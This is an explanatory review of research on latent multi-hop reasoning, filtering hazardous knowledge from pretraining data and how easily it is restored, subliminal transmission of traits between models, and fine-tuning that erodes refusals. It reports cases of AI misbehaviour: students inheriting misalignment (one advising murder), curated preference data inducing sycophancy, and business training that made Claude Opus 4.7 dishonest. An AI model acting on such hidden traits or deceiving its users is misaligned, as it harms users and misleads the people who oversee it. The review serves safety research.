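*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a primer on the field, gives the example of a question asking who won the Nobel literature prize in Taylor Swift's birth year. Answering takes two steps, or hops, because the model must find the year (1989) and then that year's winner. The year is the bridge between them. The task is easy if the model writes down the year first, but a model that must answer at once has to do both steps internally.

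Berglund and colleagues had already found that models struggle to combine facts from separate training documents. In one version of their chatbot experiment, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to connect one document about the company with another about the chatbot's job. The best model scored 9% on this version.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ran a more controlled test. They invented 693 trios of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 trios, the training data also included the question that joins the two facts ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer, to teach the skill. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. They tested Llama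 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on these 243 trios. All four models could recall the single facts and did well on the joint question when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer directly, they did no better than chance.

Further experiments with Llama 3 8B narrowed down the cause. Storing the first fact in earlier layers than the second did not help, and neither did extra training to make the model represent the bridge, Hay, partway through. The model did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also had some success when one of the facts came from pretraining. For example, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes say who created Scala when the question mentioned only the person. Across 17 datasets, it answered about 20% of such questions correctly.

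Balesni and colleagues suspect the problem lies in how the model represents the bridge, Hay. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, but to look up Hay's birthplace it needs Hay in a form that can serve as an input. When the model writes the name down, it reads the name back as input, and the problem disappears.

This difference probably explains why training on thousands of distances can work when training on two plain facts fails. All the distance examples mention the same code name, and each pushes the model to associate it with the same city, so their effects add up during training. Nothing in the separate documents pushes the model to associate Russ with Showing, so it would have to connect them when answering, by using the result of one lookup in another. The food questions in *Connecting the Dots* do involve two steps, but the second, from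 a country to its dishes, uses knowledge from pretraining. A lot of indirect evidence about one thing may therefore be easier for a model to learn from than a short chain of separate facts, though a human investigator would find the chain much easier.

The two-hop failure does little to protect a secret, because a model that knows both facts can usually combine them by writing out its reasoning. The written reasoning does help developers, since anyone who reads it can see the model combine the facts.

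### What newer models change

In 2026, several groups tested whether the two-hop failure is permanent. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports the same pattern in a much larger set of 100,000 individuals. For a held-out group, models could name a person's friend and give the friend's birthday, but almost always failed when asked for the birthday of the person's friend. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that a standard transformer answered almost no two-hop questions if the bridge had never appeared in a two-hop training example. They then designed a network that passes the bridge back to itself as if it were a new token. Two of its three versions answered nearly all of these questions when trained to predict only the answer. When trained to predict every token, as language models normally are, the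 network improved for a while and then got worse.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, traces the failure to where fine-tuning stores a new fact. Fine-tuning stores it near the model's output, but the second step reads the bridge from the middle layers. This fits well with what Balesni and colleagues suspected about outputs and inputs. When new facts are stored with Shi's method, Qwen and Llama models combine them more often than facts the models had already learned. The method also works on Balesni and colleagues' test. The failure therefore comes from ordinary fine-tuning, and a different training method can remove it.

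Larger models have become better at combining facts from pretraining, without any special method. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions they were unlikely to have seen, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year (1900 + the atomic number of technetium). The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
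|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The figures for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with the numbers 1 to 300 added after the question. These numbers carry no information but give the model more tokens to compute over. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Its reasoning cannot be turned off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and says there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning inflated its scores. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

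*ImplicitHop* (2026) reports similar results for open models. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could recall every fact involved, but from memory they correctly answered between 37% and 64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of those with four or more hops. When the prompt included the facts, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three hops.

Smaller models struggle to combine facts even when the prompt states them. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), 8-billion-parameter transformers trained from scratch on a trillion tokens answered only about half of the simplest two-hop questions correctly. Guessing would get a third right.

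These results show that language models can chain facts without writing them down, at least when the facts are well known and the chains are short. This matters for data screening because most scattered evidence would be in the pretraining data. A model can more easily combine facts it learned from many pretraining documents than facts it learned in a brief fine-tuning run, so a large model can probably do more with its pretraining data than the failures on invented facts suggest.

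There is little recent evidence on inductive reasoning. The most recent published rerun of the Locations and Functions tasks appears to be from 2025, when Wang and colleagues tested a model with 12 billion parameters and found that the result depended on which layers they trained. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that stronger models are better at inferring latent facts, but two models from one company, with undisclosed differences in design and training, are too few to show a trend.

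## Does removing dangerous documents keep a model ignorant?

Developers who want a model to know little about, say, biological weapons can remove documents on the subject from its pretraining data. Several groups have trained models from scratch with and without such documents. The models trained without them do worse on the removed subject and about as well on most others, though further training can bring back some of the knowledge. Researchers don't yet know whether a capable model could also rebuild it from the ordinary science left in the data.

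Some developers already use this kind of filtering. OpenAI's documentation for the open-weight model it released in 2025, quoted by Fortune (2025), describes removing harmful content "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Anyone can download and change an open-weight model's weights, so the developer can't rely on monitoring or on training the model to refuse. The Ukrainian outlet InternetUA reported that in October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Reflection AI's filtering was less extensive. It filtered Beam's data for personal information and "not safe for work" content, and plans more specific detection of individual harms for future training data.

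### Filtering whole documents

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public experiment. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, and used a two-stage filter to remove text related to biological threats from some of the models' training data.

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject. A program then searched all the training data for these terms. It kept about 92% of documents without further checks and passed on the rest, which contained at least two of the terms.
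2. A classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents estimated how likely each of the remaining documents was to be about the unwanted subject. The program removed those above a threshold.

The first stage can also work alone, as a stricter filter that removes everything it flags. O'Brien and colleagues used it this way for most of pretraining and removed 8.42% of documents. They compared the two versions on the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more specialised text. The word list alone removed 9.36% of those documents. Adding the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents and reduced the share removed to 4.96%. Running it took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

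To measure what the models knew, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version that doesn't show the options together, and instead tests which answer the model assigns the highest probability after the question.

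On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models given a special safeguard after training. The researchers saw no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading outside biology. They caution that removing so much training data could have effects that standard tests don't detect.

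In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) aimed to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They tried six kinds of classifier on test documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written policy in its prompt was the most accurate, but running it on the whole dataset would have cost too much. They instead scored every document with a much smaller fine-tuned model and removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data.

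Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the share of above-chance performance that survived was

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filter therefore removed about a third of the model's score above chance. Scores for general knowledge, chemistry and biology, prose, and code did not fall significantly, and the results for mathematics were noisy. Even the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that knew the subject well.

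Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's accuracy can poorly predict how well it works as a filter. When they added Claude's judgement as a second step, the trained model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than with no filtering. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the documents they used to compare the classifiers.

### Filtering single tokens

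Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder to label individual tokens in their medical filtering experiments. This tool breaks a model's activations down into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. The labelling had four steps.

1. A language model read a short description of each feature and picked out the medical ones. About 600 of these passed a check on the quality of their descriptions.
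2. A program marked a token as medical if at least two of these features responded strongly to it. It then extended the mark to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter".
3. The researchers trained a small classifier on the marked text and used it to label every token in the pretraining data.
4. They trained new language models in a way that kept them from learning to predict the medical tokens.

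For the last step they tried two methods. Loss masking leaves the text as it is but drops the flagged tokens from the loss:

loss = − Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 0 if the classifier flagged that token and 1 if it didn't. Suppose the text is "After the ibuprofen she felt well enough to walk home", and the classifier flags only "ibuprofen". The model is never trained to predict that word, but the word is still in its context when it predicts "felt well enough", so it can learn something about what ibuprofen does. The second method, removal, prevents this by replacing each flagged token with a placeholder, but it leaves gaps in the text.

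Removing individual tokens had a much larger effect than filtering whole documents. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. With document filtering, the difference was about 30 times. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When models answered health questions in their own words, token filtering cut correctness by a factor of ten or more, according to an LLM judge. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep, and had no visible effect on more distant subjects.

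The models still recognised medical text as a category. Rathi and Radford trained them to refuse health questions while answering others. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, and refused hardly any ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents, however, refused ordinary questions nearly as often as health questions.

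### How well the ignorance survives

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 305 million tokens of text on biological threats, across 10,000 updates. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that scrambles the model's activations on harmful text, quickly stopped working even when the extra training used only Wikipedia articles. Training on those articles did not raise the filtered models' scores.

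By another measure, the ignorance is easy to undo. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical fifth of a pretraining dataset and counted how many tokens of medical articles it took to bring a model's loss on such articles back to the unfiltered model's level. They also tried strengthening the filter by following every 50 ordinary updates with one in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which was meant to make the model worse at predicting them. The table gives their results for models with about a billion parameters, where "unlearning" means an attempt to erase the knowledge after pretraining.

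| Method | Medical tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with reversed updates during pretraining | 2.09 million |

These models had trained on about 20 billion tokens, so 0.10 million is roughly 0.0005% of their pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues used 3,000 times as much text without fully restoring their models' scores. The two results may be compatible because they come from different measures. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their style and vocabulary, but it needs facts to answer questions. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes guarding against this problem by including papers on other subjects, in the same format, in the general training data.

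The cost of computing may not be much of an obstacle either. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Restoring the lost performance took at most about $80 of computing, even for the largest model. They estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, although those runs did not fully restore the models' performance. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable data to be harder to get than computing power, and note that WMDP and its associated datasets cost over $200,000 to make.

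Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models answered well when the prompt contained the abstract. A model that can search the web could find such material itself. The 2025 paper played this down, arguing that a person could use the same search tool without the model. O'Brien (2026) has since withdrawn that argument, because AI agents now do so much of the work for their users, and worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering.

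### The case that a model can rebuild what is missing

In the cases so far, the knowledge came back through new training data or the prompt. *Connecting the Dots* addresses the risk that a model could instead infer it from the training documents that remain. A developer might delete every statement of a hazardous fact but leave evidence for it, for example in descriptions of standard laboratory methods. If a model can infer the location of an unnamed city from distances, it might also infer the deleted fact.

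A commenter on O'Brien's summary of *Deep Ignorance* made a broader version of the argument. General physics, descriptions of experiments, fiction and news reports may all contain "shadows" of the removed knowledge, and a model that reasons well could piece it together from them. Preventing this would mean removing most of physics and chemistry or weakening the model's reasoning, and either would make the model far less useful.

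Filters can also miss text that improves a model's ability in a subject without being about that subject. Rathi and Radford want to remove any text that makes the model better at medicine, but their classifier looks for text about medicine. They acknowledge that some influential text could pass unnoticed.

The protein models give some quantitative evidence that ability in a removed subject can come from the remaining data. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well the models ranked the effects of mutations by correlating the rankings with laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement. Between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196. For models trained without viral proteins, it rose by 0.071, or 36% as much (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). The filter used database labels for the organism each protein came from, so missed viral proteins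 are a less likely explanation than missed documents would be for web text. But the filter left in closely related proteins from other organisms, which probably helped. The gain may also have come from general regularities of proteins, and learning those is quite different from working out one particular missing fact.

The result for Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to interpret. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the filtered model scored 81%, against 90.5% for a version without the safeguards, and it also beat the company's previous model. The filtered model kept most of the ability. This could be because the filter missed some of the relevant data, or because attacking software relies heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to preserve.

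Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a method meant to replace filtering, which gives a model a separate group of weights for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, only the virology group changes, and the developer can delete that group afterwards. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering out the subject. However, the paper notes that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either method to separate them.

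### The case that it stays ignorant

The test results, however, support the view that removing dangerous documents keeps a model ignorant. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on plenty of ordinary science, yet they scored no better than chance on the harder version of WMDP-Bio. If they had rebuilt much of the missing knowledge during training, their scores should have been higher. *Connecting the Dots* also expresses doubt that the models of 2024 could rebuild such knowledge, since real cases would be far more complex than the paper's tasks.

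Making filtered models larger has not helped them catch up with unfiltered ones either. The gap widened with scale for Rathi and Radford's models and for the protein models, and GRAM showed the same pattern. This is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the unfiltered models were improving too. In the protein experiment, the filtered models got better at the removed subject even as the gap widened.

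O'Brien and colleagues also added falsified documents to the filtered data to teach the models wrong answers about biological threats, but scores on the threat questions often went up. The researchers suspect that the documents merely made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess. A higher score is therefore not enough to show that a filtered model has reconstructed the missing facts.

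Much of the disagreement arises because filters differ in how much they remove. The experiments with the clearest effects used broad filters. Rathi and Radford targeted the whole of medicine, and the word list in *Deep Ignorance* discarded about one document in twelve, which must have included a lot of harmless biology. Such broad filters remove much of the indirect evidence along with the direct statements. The worry in *Connecting the Dots* is about a narrower filter that deletes only the direct statements. Chen and colleagues came closer to that by targeting weapons information specifically, and their model kept two-thirds of its above-chance score. The studies used different models and data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

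The tests also don't measure whether a model can work out something it never learned, which matters more now than it did in 2024. Nearly all of them measure what a model can recall or recognise without writing out any reasoning. The models were small by current standards, and those in *Deep Ignorance* had no training in following instructions. Larger models can work through a problem step by step, so they might derive the missing knowledge even if they score at chance on a recall test.

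### No direct test

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test directly whether a model can rebuild knowledge that a filter removed. Researchers could run such a test with a harmless fact. They would have to establish that no document in the training data states the fact and that the documents together imply it. They would then compare the model with one trained on the same data without the indirect evidence.

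Existing work has studied controlled data and realistic data separately. *Connecting the Dots* controlled exactly what its training examples stated and implied, but it used fine-tuning data made for the experiment. The filtering experiments used realistic pretraining data, where nobody can be sure that the filter removed every direct statement of the dangerous facts. When a filtered model answers a question correctly, it may have inferred the fact from other documents, read it in one the filter missed, or guessed.

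So far, there is good evidence that filtering keeps smaller models from recalling specialised facts, but much less that it would stop a stronger model from working them out. Filtering also seems to work better for removing factual knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained on data without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour, even after safety training. They suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, which a filter can find, whereas a tendency such as toxicity can emerge without such documents.

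## How can examples pass on a trait that none of them shows?

A model can pick up preferences, habits and dispositions from data with no visible connection to them. The clearest demonstrations use lists of numbers written by another model. In a related effect, fine-tuning on ordinary, well-meant examples can accidentally make a model more willing to help with harmful requests.

### A fondness for owls

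Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint, and the journal *Nature* published the study in April 2026. In the main experiment, a "teacher" model wrote the training data for a "student", both copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers told the teacher to love owls in a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The teacher then answered thousands of prompts unrelated to animals. In a typical prompt, the researchers gave it three numbers, such as 796, 689 and 494, and asked for up to ten more.

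The researchers kept only the answers that were plain lists of numbers and fine-tuned the student on them, without the owl prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. Students of a teacher with no such prompt chose owls 12% of the time, so training on numbers does not by itself create the preference.

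*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) recounts another control, in which shuffling the numbers within the answers destroyed the effect. Shuffling changes only the order of the numbers, so the effect can't come solely from individual numbers acting as code words for owls. The student also picked up the trait reliably only when it and the teacher were the same model or very closely related.

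Harmful traits passed from teacher to student too. After training on the filtered output of a misaligned teacher, one student advised a user who had had enough of their husband to murder him in his sleep. But the preferences that Cloud and colleagues studied most, such as favourite animals and trees, were simple. A press notice from Nature Asia lists this as a limitation of the study, and it is still unclear how more complex traits might pass on.

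### Why copying one behaviour brings others

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of this. If a teacher and a student start from the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs for one small enough step moves it towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the outputs are about.

A simplified version of the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose both models start from the weights θ₀, and training gives the teacher a trait by changing its weights by a small amount Δ. On any input x, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how fast each output changes with each weight. If the loss is half the squared difference between the two outputs, one training step on x changes the student's weights by

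δ = η · JᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step, as before. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

Δ · δ = η · ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction whenever the teacher's change affects its output on x at all. This holds even if x has nothing to do with the trait. The loss that language models use adds a factor to the formula but doesn't change the sign.

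An invented model with two weights, a and b, makes this concrete. Both weights start at 0, and the model's liking for owls equals a. It also responds to two number prompts, with outputs a + 2b and a − 2b. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 1, which incidentally changes both of its number outputs from 0 to 1. The student now trains to match those outputs, with a step size of 0.1:

- the first prompt changes a by +0.1 and b by +0.2
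- the second prompt changes a by +0.1 and b by −0.2

The changes to b cancel when averaged over the two prompts, and the change to a remains. If training continues until the student matches both number outputs, a reaches 1 and the student's preference for owls becomes as strong as the teacher's.

The shared starting weights matter because the same weights might have different effects in a separately trained student. For example, its first number output might be −a + 2b, and matching the teacher's output would then lower a. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* similarly compares the teacher to a random network that scrambles its preference into numbers. A student can recover the preference from the numbers only if it has the same scrambling built in.

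The theorem covers a single small step, but fine-tuning takes many. As *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, the proof does not guarantee that later steps will keep pointing towards the teacher, especially once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied a whole training run, using a small image network from the original study. The network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three more that mean nothing. The teacher learned to read handwritten digits with the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to copy only the teacher's three meaningless outputs, on pictures of random noise. It never trained on a digit, yet over 100 runs it recognised an average of 55% of handwritten digits, where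 guessing would get about 10%.

At each training step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that would improve the copying with the direction that would improve digit reading. The two were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap). But the overlap was positive on 78% of steps, and these tiny contributions added up. When the researchers removed the overlapping part of each update, the student copied the meaningless outputs just as well, but its digit-reading accuracy fell to 10%. They also tried a published defence that keeps the student close to its original behaviour early in training. It slowed the effect, but the student still reached 49% accuracy.

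### What the student picks up

The owl experiment doesn't quite fit the theorem, because a teacher that differs from the student only in its prompt has the same weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues offer a way to connect the two in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts on a model much like the steering vectors that Wang and colleagues added to Gemma in the cities experiment. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers then gives the student a similar vector.

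To test this, they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing its numbers, and students picked up almost nothing. When they removed the corresponding vector from a trained student, more than half of the new preference disappeared. The vector therefore explains most of the effect, but not all of it. It also helps to predict which traits students will pick up. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector directly to the model did not make it name the animal, and no student learned to prefer these animals either.

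On this account, a vector for cats brings cats into a model's text about animals and also slightly changes which numbers the model tends to write. The first effect is similar in any model that has learned about cats, and the filter removes it. The second comes from chance details of one model's weights, and the filter misses it because the numbers look normal. Blank and colleagues checked this with two open models, Qwen and OLMo. Adding a trait's vector to a model generally helped it predict numbers written by a copy of itself with that trait, but adding OLMo's own vector made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

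Only a few of the numbers seem to pass on the trait. Simon Schrodi and colleagues, whose work Blank and colleagues summarise, traced the effect to "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. Excluding these tokens from training removes the effect.

The student doesn't always receive exactly the teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared 30 favourite colours and found that students often became fonder of related colours as well. Similar traits tended to strengthen together early in training and diverge later.

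### An artifact of one training method?

The main criticism came in June 2026, when Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA, a method that trains only a small add-on to the model. A setting called the rank determines the add-on's size. In their experiments with Qwen 2.5, the effect grew with rank up to a point and then shrank. It was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and it never appeared for dolphins. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, did not pass on the trait. Blank and colleagues also found no effect from full fine-tuning in any of three models.

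Nief and colleagues also showed that the trait depends heavily on the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The researchers fine-tuned students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using that prompt, a similar one about ChatGPT, or an empty one, and then tested each student with all three. The table gives the highest share across ranks of answers that mentioned wolves.

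| Prompt during fine-tuning | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt | Tested with an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 13.1% |
| ChatGPT | 1.0% | 97.9% | 13.3% |
| Empty | 2.6% | 19.1% | 19.9% |

When the student was tested with the same prompt it had trained with, the effect ranged from modest to nearly total. With a different prompt, the result depended on the test prompt and hardly at all on the training prompt, which suggests that almost nothing carried over. Most of the effect remained even when the researchers switched off the add-on everywhere except at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt.

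*Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, answers the part of the criticism about LoRA. It repeated the number experiment on the same Qwen model but tuned the step size separately for each rank, and the rise and fall disappeared. Small add-ons picked up the trait from 10,000 examples. Larger ones needed more data, but with 250,000 examples, add-ons of every rank picked it up. Full fine-tuning also passed on the trait, and its results came close to LoRA's as the data grew towards a million examples.

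Variety mattered more than repetition. At the higher ranks, training twice on 25,800 different lists had more effect than training 40 times on the same 10,000. This fits the divergence-token explanation. Many traits could explain any one of these tokens, but only the teacher's real trait is consistent with all of them, so a new list can add evidence that a repeated list can't.

The reply also shows how earlier tests could have missed a weak effect. In one run with full fine-tuning, the student's sampled answers almost never mentioned cats for the first thousand steps, even though the probability it gave to the word "cat" rose smoothly throughout.

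"Artifact" is therefore too strong a word, at least if it means that only LoRA produces the effect. But the reply doesn't test the dependence on the system prompt, which remains the better reason to call the effect fragile. It's doubtful that this fragility offers much comfort in practice, because developers often run a model with the same system prompt they used in fine-tuning, and Nief and colleagues found that the formatting tokens around every message are sometimes enough. The dependence could also hide the trait from a tester who uses a different prompt.

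The strongest results for number lists come from GPT models that Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method, so outsiders can't tell whether those results depend on LoRA. Results from open models are weaker and less consistent, and Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1.

The effect requires closely related models, which also limits the risk, though developers may often meet that condition. Training a model on another model's output is routine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data. It doesn't name those models or describe how closely they are related to Opus 4.8. Cloud suggested in VentureBeat's *Subliminal learning* that developers could reduce the risk by using a teacher model from a different family, or one built on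 a different base model.

### Signals that cross between models

That precaution works for number lists but not for every kind of data. Developers also train models on preference data, where each example contains a prompt, a better response and a worse one. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) that training on a subset of an ordinary preference dataset can give a model a particular taste, a different persona, or a habit of answering in a language that appears nowhere in the data. Each example is only weakly correlated with the trait, but the correlations are in the same direction and add up during training. The same subset had the same effect on models with different designs.

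Every example in such a subset is genuine. Similarly, someone can make a fair coin look biased by keeping some real flips and dropping others. Screening each item separately does not help, for the same reason that it could not tell the two coin datasets apart.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms the result for more worrying traits. Several different models trained on subsets of a public preference dataset all became more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree) or more misaligned, depending on the subset, than models trained on a random sample of the same data. According to the LessWrong reply to the LoRA criticism, the effect of preference data on stories the model wrote grew stronger at higher LoRA ranks. The effect had grown weaker with number lists, so no simple rule about LoRA covers both cases.

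Traits can also cross between model families in normal-looking text. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes passing on a positive view of Catholicism, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan this way. Traits probably cross more easily in text than in numbers because different models learn from much the same writing, and so associate similar words and styles with New York or Stalin. Nothing in that writing connects owls with the number 796, so each model has its own accidental link between the two.

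Even the choice between two responses can carry a little of this signal. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 write several number lists for each prompt. A second copy, prompted to love a certain animal, judged which list was better. The neutral copy then trained on its own lists, labelled with the judge's preferences, so each comparison conveyed a single bit of information. It became fonder of the judge's favourite animal, and less fond of that animal when the researchers swapped the "better" and "worse" labels. The effects were small and varied between the three animals, with the weakest for pandas. But the setup resembles common practice, since many developers now use an LLM judge to produce preference data.

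### Losing refusals by accident

In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately gave a model a trait and then watched it spread. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the owl study for *Nature*, told Live Science that accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies. The best-documented accident of this general kind doesn't require a teacher with a hidden trait.

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning on harmless data can undo part of that training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Dolly and Alpaca, two popular collections of everyday instructions and answers. They used 14,624 examples from each collection, in versions that leave out anything related to safety. They then gave the models 440 unsafe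 requests on subjects such as hate speech, fraud and terrorism.

In every combination of model and dataset, the fine-tuned model complied with substantially more of these requests than the original. The results also varied a good deal between runs. After four passes through Dolly, two Llama models whose training differed only in the random seed complied with 73% and 82% of the requests. A developer who tests a single fine-tuned model could therefore misjudge how much safety is lost.

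Somewhat larger models have the same weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school mathematics problems made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B substantially less safe, though fine-tuning on openly harmful data did more damage. The difference can be large. Fraser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models refused all unsafe requests before fine-tuning on harmful examples and only about 1% afterward.

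Some of the reported loss may come from the way researchers count refusals. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) tests Qwen2.5-3B after training on 2,000 mathematics problems. It warns that searching for stock phrases misses some refusals because fine-tuning changes a model's style, and it uses an LLM judge instead. Fraser and colleagues also used a trained model to classify the answers, so this problem is unlikely to explain their results.

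Fraser and colleagues tested whether the data or the act of fine-tuning caused the damage. They kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones Llama wrote. Fine-tuning Llama on its own answers did far less damage, and one pass through the Dolly version even made it slightly safer. The content or style of the original answers must therefore cause most of the loss of safety. A model already gives high probability to text like its own, so training on such text probably changes the model little.

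In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) identified one direction in Llama 3's activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and another that separates complying from refusing. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the model could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but its activations had shifted towards complying.

This makes sense because instruction datasets contain thousands of examples in which someone asks for something and gets a helpful answer, and these versions contain no requests that call for a refusal. Zhang and colleagues attribute the change to the cumulative effect of all the examples, although some contribute more than others. In their tests on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, open-ended questions with long answers did the most damage. They also cite studies in which standard toxicity filters failed to identify the examples responsible,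 as expected, since those examples contain nothing toxic.

The loss of refusals is therefore a case of harmless examples adding up to harm. Unlike the number lists in subliminal learning, which have no visible connection with owls, every instruction example shows the habit of giving people what they ask for. This habit is good within the dataset and becomes harmful only when the model extends it to requests it should refuse. A developer who knows about the problem can therefore expect it from the kind of data alone and test for it after every fine-tuning run.

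### Business training and dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic has reported a side effect of training that may be similar. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes tests by Andon Labs, whose Vending-Bench 2 puts a model in charge of a simulated retail business. Earlier Claude models had behaved badly in this simulation, but Opus 4.8 did not. Anthropic says this may be because it removed some of the training it had used for the previous model, Opus 4.7. That training covered business skills and resisting hostile agents, and Anthropic found that it "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty".

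The removal made Opus 4.8 less successful in business, because the model fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals with other agents. Anthropic says it is working on training that would restore these skills without bringing back the misconduct.

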